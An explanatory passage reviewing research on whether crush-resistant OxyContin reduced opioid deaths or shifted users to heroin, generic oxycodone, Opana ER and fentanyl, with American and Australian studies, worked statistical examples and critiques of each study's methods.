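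The claim, often repeated in later papers, that 70% of the people who switched drugs went to heroin is based on only 37 people. Of the 51 who switched, 37 gave answers that the researchers could classify, and 26 of those named heroin. Those 26 were 70% of the people with classifiable answers, 51% of everyone who switched and 17% of everyone who had misused the old pill. When asked why they chose heroin, 17 of the 26 said it was cheaper and easier to get than other opioids, and 10 said they wanted a stronger high.

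The interviews also help explain why OxyContin misuse stopped falling. Of 88 people who had used both versions to get high, 30 defeated the new pill's barrier and kept mainly injecting or snorting it. Another 20 had mostly swallowed the old pill and did the same with the new one, so the barrier made no difference to them. The remaining 38 switched from mainly injecting or snorting to mainly swallowing, which is less dangerous, so the new pill may have done some good even among people who kept misusing the drug.

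Everyone in the study was entering treatment for addiction, so the 2014 interviews could not include people who gave up drugs when the pill changed in 2010 and never needed treatment. The share who stopped, 3.3%, is therefore probably lower than it would be among OxyContin misusers in general. The interviewees had also volunteered to give up their anonymity, and many were recalling decisions from years earlier. According to Washington University School of Medicine's *Harder-to-abuse OxyContin doesn’t stop illicit use* (2015), the survey's funding came through a Denver health authority that collects subscription fees from 14 drug companies, and the researchers also had private university money.

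### Fewer reported deaths from OxyContin

Sessler, Downing and colleagues (2014), in *Reductions in reported deaths following the introduction of extended-release oxycodone (OxyContin)*, studied deaths that doctors, relatives and others had reported to Purdue. All six authors worked for the company. Purdue received reports of 131 OxyContin deaths with a known date in the year before the switch and 23 in the third year after it, a fall of 82%. Reported overdose deaths fell by 87%.

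The team checked some alternative explanations. Prescriptions fell by only 12% over the same period, so a decline in medical use can't account for much of the change. Non-fatal reports fell much less, from 384 to 294 a quarter, so people had not just stopped sending reports. The ratio of OxyContin deaths to all oxycodone deaths reported to the FDA also fell, from 21% to 8% by the second year.

These reports cover only deaths that someone chose to tell the company about, and the main analysis left out another 376 reports because they gave no date of death. More fundamentally, the study counted only deaths involving OxyContin. If a man stopped crushing OxyContin, took up heroin and died of an overdose, his death would be missing from Purdue's figures, which would make the new pill look safer. The study is good evidence that OxyContin killed fewer people, but researchers also had to count deaths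 from substitutes to find out whether total overdose deaths fell.

### Separating the pill from everything else

Heroin deaths in the United States were roughly stable for a decade, then more than tripled between 2010 and 2014, from 1.0 to 3.4 per 100,000 people. The timing suggests the new pill was responsible, but heroin was also getting cheaper, states were tightening prescribing rules, and the country was coming out of a deep recession.

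A method called difference-in-differences can separate the new pill's effect from such national changes. Researchers compare places that the pill affected a lot with places it affected only slightly, and check whether the first group changed more. The table gives invented figures for two states.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| State A, heroin deaths per 100,000 | 1.0 | 3.0 | +2.0 |
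| State B, heroin deaths per 100,000 | 1.2 | 2.0 | +0.8 |
| State A, share of people misusing OxyContin | 1.0% | 0.5% | −0.5 points |
| State B, share of people misusing OxyContin | 0.3% | 0.2% | −0.1 points |

A simple before-and-after comparison in State A would blame the new pill for all 2.0 extra deaths. But State B had little OxyContin misuse to begin with and its heroin deaths rose anyway, presumably because of national changes such as cheaper heroin. Subtracting the increase in State B leaves

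2.0 − 0.8 = 1.2 extra deaths per 100,000

Misuse fell by 0.5 percentage points in State A and 0.1 in State B, a difference of 0.4 points. Each percentage point of reduced misuse therefore goes with 1.2 / 0.4 = 3.0 extra heroin deaths per 100,000.

The method works only if heroin deaths would have risen by the same amount in both states had the pill never changed, which researchers call the parallel trends assumption. If a new heroin network had moved into State A in late 2010, researchers would wrongly attribute the deaths it caused to the new pill. They can't test the assumption directly, because they can't observe what would have happened if Purdue had kept selling the old pill. But they can check whether heroin deaths followed similar trends in both states before the change, and the assumption is more believable if they did.

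### More heroin deaths where misuse had been common

Alpert and colleagues applied this method to every state, using death certificates from 1999 to 2013. They measured each state's exposure by the share of people who had misused OxyContin between 2004 and 2009, which ranged from 0.26% in Illinois to 1.15% in Rhode Island. The US government's National Institute on Drug Abuse helped fund the work.

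In their preferred estimate, each extra percentage point of earlier misuse was associated with 2.5 more heroin deaths per 100,000 people in 2013 and a 0.8-point larger fall in misuse. Dividing 2.5 by 0.8, as in the example, gives about 3.1 more heroin deaths per 100,000 people for each point by which misuse fell.

No two states differed by a whole percentage point; even the gap between Illinois and Rhode Island was smaller. A more realistic comparison is between an average state and one where misuse had been higher by a typical amount (one standard deviation). By 2013, the second state would have had 0.57 more heroin deaths per 100,000 people because of the change. That is large compared with the average before the change, which was about 1.06.

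The evidence that the new pill caused these deaths is fairly strong. Before 2010, states with high and low OxyContin misuse had almost the same heroin death rates, which followed the same trend. The rates diverged in 2011, the first full year of the new pill. Earlier misuse of OxyContin predicted the increase, while misuse of painkillers in general did not. Heroin prices did not fall faster in the high-misuse states. Leaving out Florida, which was closing clinics that sold opioids to almost anyone, barely changed the estimate. Some researchers still doubt that the new pill drove the heroin epidemic, partly because heroin use had begun to rise before 2010.

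The most quoted result is that the new pill caused as much as 80% of the growth in heroin deaths. The national heroin death rate rose by 101% between 2010 and 2013. Using their model, Alpert and colleagues estimated that it would have risen by 21% in a place with no OxyContin misuse. The 80-point difference is about 80% of the total rise. But no state had zero misuse, so the estimate extends the trend beyond the available data, and the 80% is best treated as an upper estimate.

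The team found no sign that total overdose deaths fell. Deaths from prescription opioids such as oxycodone seem to have declined somewhat in the high-misuse states, while deaths from heroin and probably from fentanyl rose. The estimated effects on total deaths were slightly above zero, but too imprecise to distinguish a modest rise from a modest fall. Prescription opioid deaths had also been growing faster in the high-misuse states before 2010, so the parallel trends assumption is harder to defend for these deaths than for heroin deaths.

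### A turning point in September 2010

Evans and colleagues used monthly figures to date the change more precisely. They treated each month from the start of 2009 to the end of 2011 as a possible turning point, fitted one curve to the data before it and another to the data after it, and looked for the month where the two curves differed most clearly. That month was August 2010 for oxycodone prescriptions, the same month as the switch, and September 2010 for heroin deaths.

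They then looked at shipments of seven other opioids and found no significant downturn in any of them at that time. Any other cause would therefore have had to affect oxycodone and heroin within weeks of the switch without affecting similar drugs. The Florida crackdown doesn't fit because most of its measures took effect in the second half of 2011. Evans and colleagues calculate that it could explain at most a quarter of the later rise in heroin deaths in the states that Florida's clinics had supplied.

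The abstract of their paper states that a heroin death replaced each opioid death that the new pill prevented. That claim is stronger than the test behind it supports. The team looked for a turning point in heroin and opioid deaths combined and found no statistically significant one. One-for-one replacement would produce that result, but so might replacement of, say, three in four deaths, if the monthly figures were too noisy to show the difference.

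The national figure also averages over differences between states. Evans and colleagues divided the states into four groups by how much oxycodone they had received and how many heroin deaths they had before the switch. They used heroin deaths as a rough measure of how easy heroin was to buy. In states with a lot of oxycodone but little heroin, the combined death rate grew more slowly after August 2010. In states with a lot of both, it grew slightly faster, if anything. Chance would not easily explain the difference between these two groups. The benefits looked smaller, though, when the team added data from 2013 and 2014, when fentanyl was spreading.

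The same pill introduced in the same week may therefore have saved lives in some states but not in others, depending on how easily people could find heroin. This is the most useful result for thinking about displacement in general, because it separates the effect of a safeguard's strength from the effect of a substitute's availability.

### How much switching cancels the benefit?

Heroin is much more dangerous than prescription opioids, so if even a minority of users switch to it, the added deaths can offset the lives saved among everyone else. Evans and colleagues estimate that about 0.15% of people who misuse painkillers die of an opioid overdose in a given year, compared with 0.5% of people who use heroin.

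Suppose that 100,000 people stop misusing painkillers. At the first rate, this prevents 150 deaths a year. If a share s of them take up heroin and the rest stop using opioids, then

change in deaths per year = 500 × s − 150

If 10% switch to heroin, there are 100 fewer deaths a year. If 30% switch, there is no change. If 50% switch, there are 100 more deaths a year, even though the other half of the group has given up opioids completely.

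This calculation uses average risks. People who crushed OxyContin were probably in more danger than the typical painkiller misuser, so deaths might not have risen unless more than 30% of them switched. But some people moved to other prescription opioids instead of quitting, which reduces the number of lives saved.

Evans and colleagues expected the balance to improve over time, because a pill that is harder to misuse should lead fewer people into addiction. But they roughly estimated the long-run benefit at only about 120 fewer deaths a year, and warned that it would be smaller if dealers kept mixing fentanyl into heroin.

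### Fentanyl, cocaine and a larger illegal market

Between 2009 and 2017, fatal overdoses grew by 27 per 100,000 residents in the ten worst-affected states and by less than one in the ten least affected, according to *The Enduring Impacts of OxyContin Reformulation*, a summary from the US National Bureau of Economic Research. It describes a study in which two members of Alpert's team extended the earlier comparison by four years. The published version, *The Evolving Consequences of OxyContin Reformulation on Drug Overdoses* (Powell and Pacula, 2021), again compared states by their earlier OxyContin misuse, this time also accounting for the overall rate of painkiller misuse.

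The link between earlier OxyContin misuse and heroin deaths kept growing until 2016. Deaths from fentanyl and similar synthetic opioids were not linked to earlier misuse until 2013, but then rose much faster in the states where OxyContin misuse had been common. The table gives the extra deaths per 100,000 in 2017 in a state where earlier misuse was one standard deviation, or 0.23 percentage points, higher.

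| Drug involved | Extra deaths per 100,000 in 2017 |
|---|---|
| Synthetic opioids, mainly fentanyl | 4.5 |
| Cocaine | 1.3 |
| All drugs | 4.7 |

The rows overlap because many people died with more than one drug in their bodies.

Powell and Pacula think the new pill enlarged the illegal market. People who had been misusing a medicine of known strength began buying from heroin dealers, and suppliers responded to the extra demand by adding fentanyl, which is cheap and very potent. Illegal drugs have no reliable labels, so buyers often couldn't tell what they were taking.

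The cocaine figures suggest that some of the victims had never misused OxyContin. Cocaine deaths rose years after 2010, along with fentanyl deaths, and cocaine deaths that did not involve synthetic opioids hardly changed. If OxyContin users had moved to cocaine, cocaine deaths should have risen soon after 2010. Either dealers were mixing fentanyl into cocaine or users were taking the two together. If dealers were mixing them, a change meant to protect people who misused OxyContin may have contributed to the deaths of people who used cocaine.

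The expected long-term drop in new addictions had not appeared by 2017. If fewer people were becoming addicted, first-time treatment admissions should have fallen in the states with the most OxyContin misuse before the reformulation, but first-time admissions for heroin rose there. First-time admissions are an imperfect measure of new addiction, since people often wait years before seeking treatment and some states reported admissions inconsistently.

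For the country as a whole, Powell and Pacula estimate that the new pill added 1.7 overdose deaths per 100,000 people in 2013 and 11.6 in 2017. The 2017 figure would mean that it more than doubled the overdose rate. The arithmetic is simple. Each extra percentage point of earlier misuse went with 20.4 more deaths per 100,000 in 2017, and Zhao and Sun (2026), in *OxyContin reformulation and drug-related-arrest rates*, put the national average misuse rate before the change at 0.567%. Multiplying the two gives

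20.4 × 0.567 ≈ 11.6

As with the 80% figure for heroin, this assumes that the pattern among real states extends to a hypothetical state with no OxyContin misuse. The model then predicts that without the new pill, overdose deaths would have gradually declined after 2010. Powell and Pacula suggest that better prescribing and treatment may have been starting to work, but they acknowledge that they may have extrapolated too far.

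The delay makes the fentanyl result less certain than the heroin result. Heroin deaths began rising within weeks of the switch, which leaves little time for another cause. Fentanyl deaths followed three years later, and in those years the states' overdose death rates could have diverged for other reasons. For example, heroin was traditionally a white powder in the eastern states and a dark tar in the western states, and dealers may have found it easier to add fentanyl to the powder. The new pill probably contributed to the growth of the illegal market, but the estimate that it doubled the national overdose rate is much less certain.

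The new pill may also have caused harms other than deaths. Powell and Pacula cite research linking it to the spread of hepatitis C, which people can catch by sharing needles. Zhao and Sun used the same kind of state comparison for 2001 to 2019 and found that drug arrests and motor vehicle thefts rose more in states where OxyContin misuse had been common. They suggest that some people stole to pay for a continuing heroin habit. The evidence on theft is fairly weak because they also examined burglary, other theft, child maltreatment and the use of food pantries. With that many outcomes, one or two may appear to change by chance.

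## Did users move to heroin or to other prescription pills?

Users moved to both, and some probably switched from OxyContin to another pill before heroin. Researchers disagree about how many took each route and how much of the rise in heroin deaths the new OxyContin caused. Alpert et al. and Evans et al. linked the new pill to heroin, but they could not separate OxyContin from other oxycodone pills because the public sales figures combined them.

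### OxyContin's share of the market

*The Washington Post* later won the release of federal records covering the pain pills shipped to US pharmacies from 2006 to 2014. In *The OxyContin Reformulation Revisited*, Zhang and Guth (2021) used these records to track OxyContin separately from all other oxycodone, which they call generic although a few of the pills were branded. OxyContin made up about 3% of the oxycodone pills sold from 2006 to 2012, but about 20% by potency because its pills were much stronger than most. In 2002, it had accounted for 68% of all oxycodone by weight.

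Zhang and Guth attribute this decline to Purdue's loss of its patent in 2004. But Purdue won its appeal in 2006, according to *Purdue's development of abuse-deterrent formulation opioids as a response to market competition*, and its rival Endo had to stop selling a copy of OxyContin by the end of that year. Even so, other makers' oxycodone was already outselling OxyContin by more than three to one, adjusted for dose, and most of it remained easy to misuse after 2010.

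To find out where OxyContin users went, Zhang and Guth compared 379 metropolitan areas. They measured each area's exposure to a drug by multiplying its local sales in 2009 by the share of people in the state who had ever misused it. After the new pill arrived, areas with above-average exposure to OxyContin lost an extra 15.1 units of OxyContin per person (in milligrams of morphine equivalent) and gained an extra 10.3 units of generic oxycodone. The share replaced was therefore

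10.3 / 15.1 ≈ 68%

This figure is uncertain because the margin of error on the 10.3 runs from a fall of about 7 units to a rise of about 28. A second analysis, which tracked the effect year by year, put the share at 55% and found a statistically significant increase in generic sales. Some of those sales may have gone to ordinary patients whose doctors changed their prescriptions. OxyContin sales also rose in areas with a lot of generic misuse, perhaps because doctors were moving patients from generics to the safer pill.

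### Why leaving out generics could mislead

Places with a lot of OxyContin misuse usually had a lot of generic misuse too, so a researcher who looks only at OxyContin may attribute the effects of both to OxyContin. For example, if heroin deaths depended only on generic misuse, they would still tend to be higher in places with more OxyContin misuse.

| OxyContin misuse | Generic misuse | Number of towns | Rise in heroin deaths per 100,000 |
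|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | 40 | 2 |
| High | Low | 10 | 1 |
| Low | High | 10 | 2 |
| Low | Low | 40 | 1 |

The average rise is (40 × 2 + 10 × 1) / 50 = 1.8 in the towns with high OxyContin misuse and (10 × 2 + 40 × 1) / 50 = 1.2 in the others. OxyContin seems to add 0.6 deaths per 100,000, although it has no effect. The difference disappears when the researcher compares towns with the same level of generic misuse. But that comparison relies on the 20 towns where one kind of misuse was common and the other was not, so small errors in measuring either can change the result substantially.

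Zhang and Guth found much the same pattern in the real data. When they looked only at OxyContin, exposure to it predicted later heroin deaths, as in the earlier studies. When they also included exposure to generics, most of that effect disappeared. Heroin deaths rose by an extra 0.7 per 100,000 in areas with high exposure to generics, and by a statistically insignificant 0.3 in areas with high exposure to OxyContin. The average heroin death rate in 2009 was about 1.3 per 100,000.

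They also sorted areas by how far OxyContin sales had fallen. Between 2009 and 2011, heroin deaths rose by 35% where sales fell most and by 37% where sales went up. If many people had switched directly from OxyContin to heroin, heroin deaths should have risen more where sales fell most.

### How strong is the case for generics?

Zhang and Guth write in their abstract that the new pill had no overall effect on heroin deaths, but their estimate is too imprecise to show this. The margin of error on the OxyContin estimate runs from about −0.1 to 0.7 deaths per 100,000, so the effect could be as large as the one they found for generics. They also contradict themselves about the year-by-year results for generics, writing in their results section that the link with heroin deaths is never statistically significant, but in their conclusion that it is significant after 2012.

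Zhang and Guth measure generic misuse indirectly, because the national drug survey asked about three older brands of oxycodone, including Percocet, but not about generics. They argue that many people who take generic oxycodone call the pills "Percs" and would answer yes to the Percocet question. This is plausible, since more than twice as many people reported misusing the three brands as reported misusing OxyContin, even though sales of those brands were tiny by comparison.

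A bigger difficulty is that the question covered lifetime misuse, so it counted people who took one Percocet decades earlier. Zhang and Guth therefore used lifetime misuse for OxyContin too, to treat both drugs alike, although earlier studies had used past-year misuse. When they used past-year misuse for OxyContin instead, it again predicted heroin deaths at the state level. They consider that comparison unfair because no past-year figure exists for generics. Their objection is reasonable, but it means the result depends partly on which drug the survey measured better.

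Alpert and colleagues found that misuse of painkillers in general did not predict the rise in heroin deaths. This is only a partial answer because it doesn't test generic oxycodone directly. Many of the people in that category took other drugs, such as hydrocodone.

In the body of their paper, Zhang and Guth accept that some OxyContin users may have switched to heroin. They reject only the idea that the new pill alone caused the heroin epidemic, and their evidence supports this narrower claim much better.

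### Opana ER, the closest substitute

*Revisiting the OxyContin Reformulation* (Graham, de New and colleagues, 2023) used the same shipment records and found that users had moved to a different pill, Opana ER. This was Endo's slow-release version of oxymorphone, an opioid about twice as strong as oxycodone. Like the old OxyContin, it was a high-dose pill that people could crush.

Use of Opana ER roughly doubled in the 18 months after OxyContin's formula changed. By January 2012, the increase equalled about 41% of the national fall in OxyContin use. In Tennessee, West Virginia and Michigan it nearly equalled the whole fall, while in New Hampshire, Maine and Hawaii it equalled only about 3%. Statistical models gave national figures of 27% to 50%. The 50% figure is probably too high, because Opana ER use had already been growing faster in states with high OxyContin use. In lawsuits, states accused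 Endo, the maker of Opana ER, of aiming its sales visits at doctors who prescribed a lot of OxyContin.

Graham and colleagues found no shift towards other oxycodone pills in the states that had used the most OxyContin, which contradicts Zhang and Guth. They compared whole states instead of metropolitan areas and measured exposure by shipments instead of misuse, but it isn't clear that either difference explains the conflict. The estimates of 41% for Opana ER and 55% or 68% for generics can't easily both be right, because together they would account for practically all of OxyContin's lost sales and leave little of the drop to be explained by people who quit or moved to heroin.

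Endo brought out a crush-resistant version of Opana ER in February 2012. Shipments of the old version had fallen by 99% by April, and total use of Opana ER soon returned to about its level before OxyContin changed. Heroin deaths then rose sharply in the states that had used the most Opana ER. Those states had shown no extra rise before 2012, so the old version seems to have delayed some people's move to heroin.

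This second wave adds to the earlier account rather than replacing it. Even after accounting for Opana ER, Graham and colleagues found that heroin deaths rose more after 2010 in states with a lot of OxyContin. The adjustment reduced the estimated effect of OxyContin after 2012 by only 15% to 20%.

They also estimated what would have happened if Opana ER use had stayed at its earlier level. In their model, heroin deaths would have risen by 231% between 2009 and 2016 instead of 343%, and deaths from prescription opioids would have risen by 3% instead of 41%. These are very large effects for a pill that started with a small share of the market. The model assumes that states with heavy Opana ER use would otherwise have followed the same path as states with little. But without Opana ER, some users might have gone to heroin in 2010.

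### From snorting to injecting

The new Opana ER was hard to crush, but people could still inject it. According to Graham and colleagues, this is why the FDA had refused to approve some of Endo's proposed claims about deterring abuse. They cite public health research linking the new pill to a rise in injection, a 2015 HIV outbreak in Indiana and clusters of a dangerous blood disorder. An ingredient in the crush-resistant coating may have contributed to the disorder.

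In March 2017, the FDA's outside advisers voted 18 to 8 that the new pill's benefits no longer outweighed its risks (UPI, 2017). On 8 June, the FDA (2017) asked Endo to take it off the market because people who injected it were spreading HIV and hepatitis C. The agency had never sought to remove an opioid from sale because of abuse. Endo agreed the following month. The FDA found that misusers had shifted from snorting the drug to injecting it after Endo changed the pill (quoted in Brennan, 2017, *Endo Pulls Opioid From US Market at FDA's Request*).

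The two crush-resistant pills therefore had opposite effects on some of the people who kept misusing them. In Cicero and Ellis's interviews, many OxyContin users had switched from injecting or snorting to swallowing, which is safer. Opana ER's safeguard blocked snorting better than injecting, and some users switched to injecting, which is more dangerous. Fewer people used Opana ER, but those who still did could infect others by sharing needles.

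### Did OxyContin misusers start using heroin?

Studies of deaths and shipments can't show whether the people who gave up OxyContin were the same people who took up heroin. *The impact of the abuse-deterrent reformulation of extended-release OxyContin* (Wolff, Dowd and colleagues, 2020) used the national drug survey to investigate this. Among adults who had misused a prescription painkiller before the reformulation, it compared the 17,000 who had misused OxyContin with the 64,400 who had misused only other painkillers.

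| In the past year | OxyContin group, 2005–2010 → 2011–2014 | Other painkillers group, 2005–2010 → 2011–2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Misused any prescription painkiller | 55.8% → 41.9% | 29.7% → 23.8% |
| Started using heroin | 1.7% → 1.7% | 0.1% → 0.2% |
| Used heroin | 5.6% → 7.4% | 0.5% → 0.7% |

After adjusting for age, income and other differences, Wolff and colleagues found that the odds of starting heroin were 58% lower in the OxyContin group than if they had followed the other group's trend. The odds of using heroin at all changed by about the same proportion in both groups. The researchers conclude that switching from OxyContin probably did not cause the rise in heroin deaths.

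The steady 1.7% is evidence against a large shift to heroin. The 58% is weaker evidence than it seems, because it comes mostly from a very low rate roughly doubling in the comparison group. Some people in that group misused generic oxycodone, so the increase would also fit Zhang and Guth's account.

In absolute terms, heroin use rose by 1.8 percentage points in the OxyContin group and by 0.2 points in the other, a ninefold difference, although the proportional increases were similar. Cheaper heroin might have raised everyone's risk by the same proportion, in which case Wolff and colleagues' reading is right. But if cheaper heroin added the same number of users per thousand people in each group, something else must have caused the larger rise in the OxyContin group. The state comparisons largely avoid this problem, because heroin death rates before 2010 were almost the same in states with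 high and low OxyContin misuse.

The survey also left out homeless people and people in institutions, and it could not include anyone who had died of an overdose. It therefore probably missed many of the people at greatest risk. The researchers questioned different people each year, so they could not follow anyone from one drug to the next. Four of the nine researchers worked for the FDA, which had approved the new pill.

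### Was the timing right?

If the new pill drove people to heroin, deaths should have begun to shift from prescription opioids to heroin soon after August 2010. Lundstrom, Dai and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Comparing the effects of decreasing prescription opioid shipments*, using 9,419 opioid deaths in West Virginia from 2005 to 2020. They tried several dates for the start of the shift to heroin and fentanyl. The best fit was three to six months after the third quarter of 2011, when total shipments of oxycodone and hydrocodone pills to the state peaked. August 2010 fitted noticeably less well. Most of the pills were hydrocodone or generic oxycodone, so the researchers suggest that the general tightening of supply mattered more than the change to OxyContin, though they acknowledge that this kind of study can't establish the cause.

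Opana ER is another possible explanation, which Lundstrom and colleagues did not test. It replaced nearly all the lost OxyContin in some states, including West Virginia, but their shipment data did not include it. With a six-month delay, their best-fitting date is the first quarter of 2012, the same quarter in which Endo changed Opana ER. Graham and colleagues' account would also predict a delayed shift to heroin in West Virginia, so the result doesn't clearly favour the generics explanation.

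People who made the switch also describe a gradual process. For *The effects of opioid policy changes on transitions from prescription opioids to heroin* (2022), Dickson-Gomez, Krechel and colleagues interviewed 148 people who used opioids in Connecticut, Kentucky and Wisconsin. Of the 134 who had started with prescription opioids, 111 later moved to heroin or fentanyl, most of them after 2010. They recalled that doctors became less willing to prescribe between about 2010 and 2016, and that pills of all kinds became scarce and expensive on the street. The researchers recruited people who were still using opioids or had done so recently, so the interviews can't show what share of all pill users switched.

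Dickson-Gomez and colleagues cite evidence that heroin use was already rising before 2010. Some of it dates the switch from pills to heroin to before most of the policy changes, and some shows that a growing number of people had been starting with heroin since 2005. This makes it unlikely that the new OxyContin started the heroin epidemic, though it could still have made it worse. An earlier rise in use also doesn't by itself explain why heroin deaths began to climb only after the pill changed.

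### Why generic copies of the old OxyContin did not return

Generic versions of the original, crushable OxyContin were an obvious substitute, but they never reached the market. Several parties had asked the FDA to clear the way for them. On 16 April 2013, the FDA (2013) announced that Purdue had withdrawn the old pill for safety reasons and that the agency would not approve copies. Purdue's patent expired the same day, so copies could otherwise have appeared soon afterwards.

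The FDA's *Determination* on OxyContin (2013) concluded that the old version's benefits no longer outweighed its risks, because the new version relieved pain equally well and was harder to snort or inject. The agency relied on laboratory tests and on a study in which recreational users enjoyed snorting the new pill less. It concluded only that the available studies of behaviour outside the laboratory "suggest, but do not confirm" less snorting and injecting. It did not discuss what people might take instead.

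Two months later, the FDA's *Determination* on Opana ER (2013) reached the opposite conclusion. The agency found that Endo had not withdrawn the original Opana ER for safety reasons, so generic copies could stay on sale. RAPS, a professional society for people who work in drug regulation, noted a possible reason that the FDA had not given, which was that copies were already on the market and a ruling in Endo's favour would have forced the agency to remove them.

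The OxyContin decision also helped Purdue commercially. The company's internal documents show that it first considered a crush-resistant pill as protection against generic competition. In 2005, one of its consultants doubted that the plan would work unless the FDA required every oxycodone pill to resist abuse. The FDA never imposed that requirement and only blocked copies of one product. Ordinary generic oxycodone stayed on sale, and no other company sold a crush-resistant oxycodone pill until 2016.

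### What the two sides share, and what would settle the rest

Zhang and Guth, and Graham and colleagues, agree with the earlier researchers that making one product harder to misuse did little to prevent misuse of its close substitutes, and that total opioid deaths did not fall. The substitutes they identify were mostly legal pills with a similar effect, which many users seem to have tried before heroin or instead of it.

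It is still uncertain how many users moved to heroin and how many to other prescription pills, but existing data could settle part of the dispute. The shipment records are public, so researchers could analyze OxyContin, generic oxycodone and Opana ER together across metropolitan areas. If the link between generics and heroin deaths disappeared once Opana ER was included, Zhang and Guth would have made the same kind of mistake they found in the earlier studies.

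Following the same people over time would be better still. Lundstrom and colleagues cite a study that linked insurance claims to death records and found no overall effect on overdoses, but insurance claims don't include pills that people buy on the street. Some of the missing information probably can't be recovered, because death certificates don't distinguish OxyContin from generic oxycodone, and it's too late to ask a national sample which pills they were misusing in 2009.

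## Does blocking one route usually push people to another?

Blocking one route usually doesn't push people to another, although opioids seem to be one of the harder cases. When police concentrate on the streets with the most crime, crime nearby is more likely to fall than to rise. When suppliers removed the carbon monoxide from British household gas, suicides in England and Wales fell by about a third. Crush-resistant OxyContin had mixed results outside the United States. Some patients in Australia and Canada moved to other prescription opioids, and the evidence conflicts on whether Australians also moved to heroin.

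### Australia's test of a crush-resistant pill

Crush-resistant OxyContin replaced the old version in Australia on 1 April 2014. American researchers had struggled to separate the pill's effect from those of clinic closures and tighter prescribing, but Australia changed little else at the time. AJMC's *Introduction of Tamper-Resistant Formulations of Opioids Has No Effect on Abuse Levels* quotes the researchers behind the main Australian evaluation as saying that opioid regulations, prescribing guidelines and limits on doctors stayed the same there from 2011 to 2016.

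That evaluation, the National Opioid Medications Abuse Deterrence (NOMAD) study, began a year before the switch. It recruited 606 people who used prescription opioids at least monthly and regularly tampered with them. Interviewers questioned them before the switch, then about a month and about a year after it, to see whether the same people changed drugs, which the American drug survey could not show. The team also surveyed about 900 people a year who injected drugs, and collected sales figures and health records from New South Wales, South Australia and Tasmania.

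The researchers analysed the sales and health records using interrupted time series analysis. This method fits a trend to the figures from before a change, projects it forward and tests whether later figures depart from it. Without a comparison group, the researchers could mistake the effect of another event for the effect of the pill. Australia's steady policies make that mistake less likely.

Injection of OxyContin fell quickly after its maker introduced a tamper-proof formula. According to Connections' *Injection and diversion of Oxycontin drops following introduction of tamper proof formula* (2015), sales of the 80-milligram pill, the one people most often injected, dropped by 24% within two months. At Sydney's supervised injecting centre, the share of visits in which people came to inject oxycodone fell from an average of 62% in the months before the switch to 5% afterwards.

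*The effect of a potentially tamper-resistant oxycodone formulation on opioid use* (Larance, Dobbins and colleagues, 2018) reports the main findings. Across the groups who injected drugs, tampering with slow-release oxycodone fell, and there was no evidence of a switch to heroin or other drugs. Conference slides by Larance, the lead researcher, show how the 606 people dealt with the new pill (*Are abuse deterrent formulations effective in reducing opioid-related harms?*, 2017).

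| | About a month after the switch | About a year after |
|---|---|---|
| Had ever tried to tamper with the new pill | 18% | 27% |
| Had ever succeeded | 12% | 22% |
| Had injected it in the past month | 6% | 7% |
| Had spent more than a day tampering, among those who tried in the past month | 33% | 4% |

The barrier became easier to defeat. By the second interview after the switch, most of those who had tried had succeeded, and few still needed more than a day, though the last figure is rough because it covers only about 40 people at each interview. But the share who had injected the pill in the past month hardly grew, which means many people learned to get round the safeguard without making a habit of it.

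The number of people who reported an overdose in the past month fell from 25 of the original 606 to 17 and then 11. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because more than a sixth of the group had dropped out by the last interview, and the dropouts would include anyone who had died of an overdose.

In the wider population, the researchers found no change in hospital admissions, emergency visits or ambulance calls for overdoses. They had no data on deaths. NDARC, the Sydney research centre that led the study, notes that about 93,000 Australians injected drugs in 2014, while 2.9 million received an opioid prescription. A pill that changes the behaviour of people who inject drugs may barely affect national figures.

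Mundipharma Australia, which sells slow-release opioids, helped fund the NOMAD study, along with the Australian government and its medical research council. Drug Topics' *Tamper-Resistant Oxycodone Reduces Use by Abusers* (2018) reports that the company had no say in the study's design. It did supply some of the sales data.

### Signs of switching in Australia

Several NOMAD researchers also worked on a study of ordinary patients, which did find switching. *Person-level changes in oxycodone use after the introduction of a tamper-resistant formulation* (Schaffer, Buckley and colleagues, 2018) used a 10% sample of Australia's subsidised prescriptions. It compared people taking slow-release oxycodone just before the new formulation was introduced (6,195) with people taking it a year earlier (6,702).

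Among patients under 45, 14.6% moved to another strong opioid in the eight months after the switch, compared with 8.8% in the same months a year earlier. The share who moved to morphine, which people could still crush, rose from 0.8% to 3.5%. Patients were no more likely than before to stop taking strong opioids altogether. Prescriptions of high-strength slow-release oxycodone fell by 31.5% among people under 65 but did not change significantly among older people, who are less likely to misuse it.

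The prescription records don't show why anyone switched. Some patients may have wanted a pill they could crush, and others may have had a doctor who used the occasion to review their treatment. Calls to a regional poisons centre about heroin did not increase, but the centre received only about seven such calls a quarter, so it could easily have missed a moderate rise.

Better evidence on heroin comes from Victoria, a state whose health records NOMAD did not use. Lam, Kuhn and colleagues (2019), in *Trends in heroin and pharmaceutical‐opioid related harms in Victoria, Australia*, counted 11,324 heroin-related ambulance attendances between April 2014 and June 2018, 39% more than the 8,176 or so expected from the earlier trend. Heroin-related emergency department visits were 19% higher than expected, while visits for prescription opioids began to fall in 2014.

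This looks much like the American pattern, but the ambulance records began only in January 2012, so the researchers had to use a little over two years of data to project the trend over the next four. Small errors in such a projection grow quickly. They also had no region without the new pill for comparison, so heroin use might have been rising for another reason. They conclude only that the new pill may explain part of the change. The Australian Bureau of Statistics' *Opioid-induced deaths in Australia* reports that heroin caused 438 deaths nationally in 2018, the most since 2000, but does not link the rise to OxyContin.

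NOMAD's last interviews were about a year after the switch, and the Victorian records cover three more years. Both findings could be right if users moved to heroin slowly, or if the people who moved were not already injecting drugs when NOMAD recruited its participants. NOMAD is good evidence against an immediate rush to heroin among people who injected OxyContin, but it can't rule out a gradual shift.

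### Why Australians didn't rush to heroin

A heroin shortage doesn't seem to be the explanation. The Australian government's health statistics agency describes the country's heroin market before 2020 as highly stable in price, purity and availability (AIHW, 2021). People who injected drugs could buy heroin, and many already did.

Larance offers a more convincing reason. She told Drug Topics that Australians who inject opioids typically use several, including heroin, and that many people in her study had used oxycodone recently but "certainly nowhere near daily". When they lost one of several drugs, they had little to replace. An American who had crushed OxyContin every day and used nothing else had to replace the whole supply or go into withdrawal.

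Prescribing and health care differed too. In her slides, Larance argues that heavy marketing and prescribing in North America exposed a large part of the population to strong opioids. Australia restricts drug advertising to patients, and its addiction treatment and clean-needle programmes reach a much larger share of those who need them than North America's do. Someone who can get treatment easily has an alternative to buying heroin. In 2019, fewer than one in a thousand Australians had used heroin in the previous year, so most patients probably didn't know anyone who could supply it. These explanations are plausible, but none of the Australian studies tested them against each other.

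### Canada changed the pill and cut the funding

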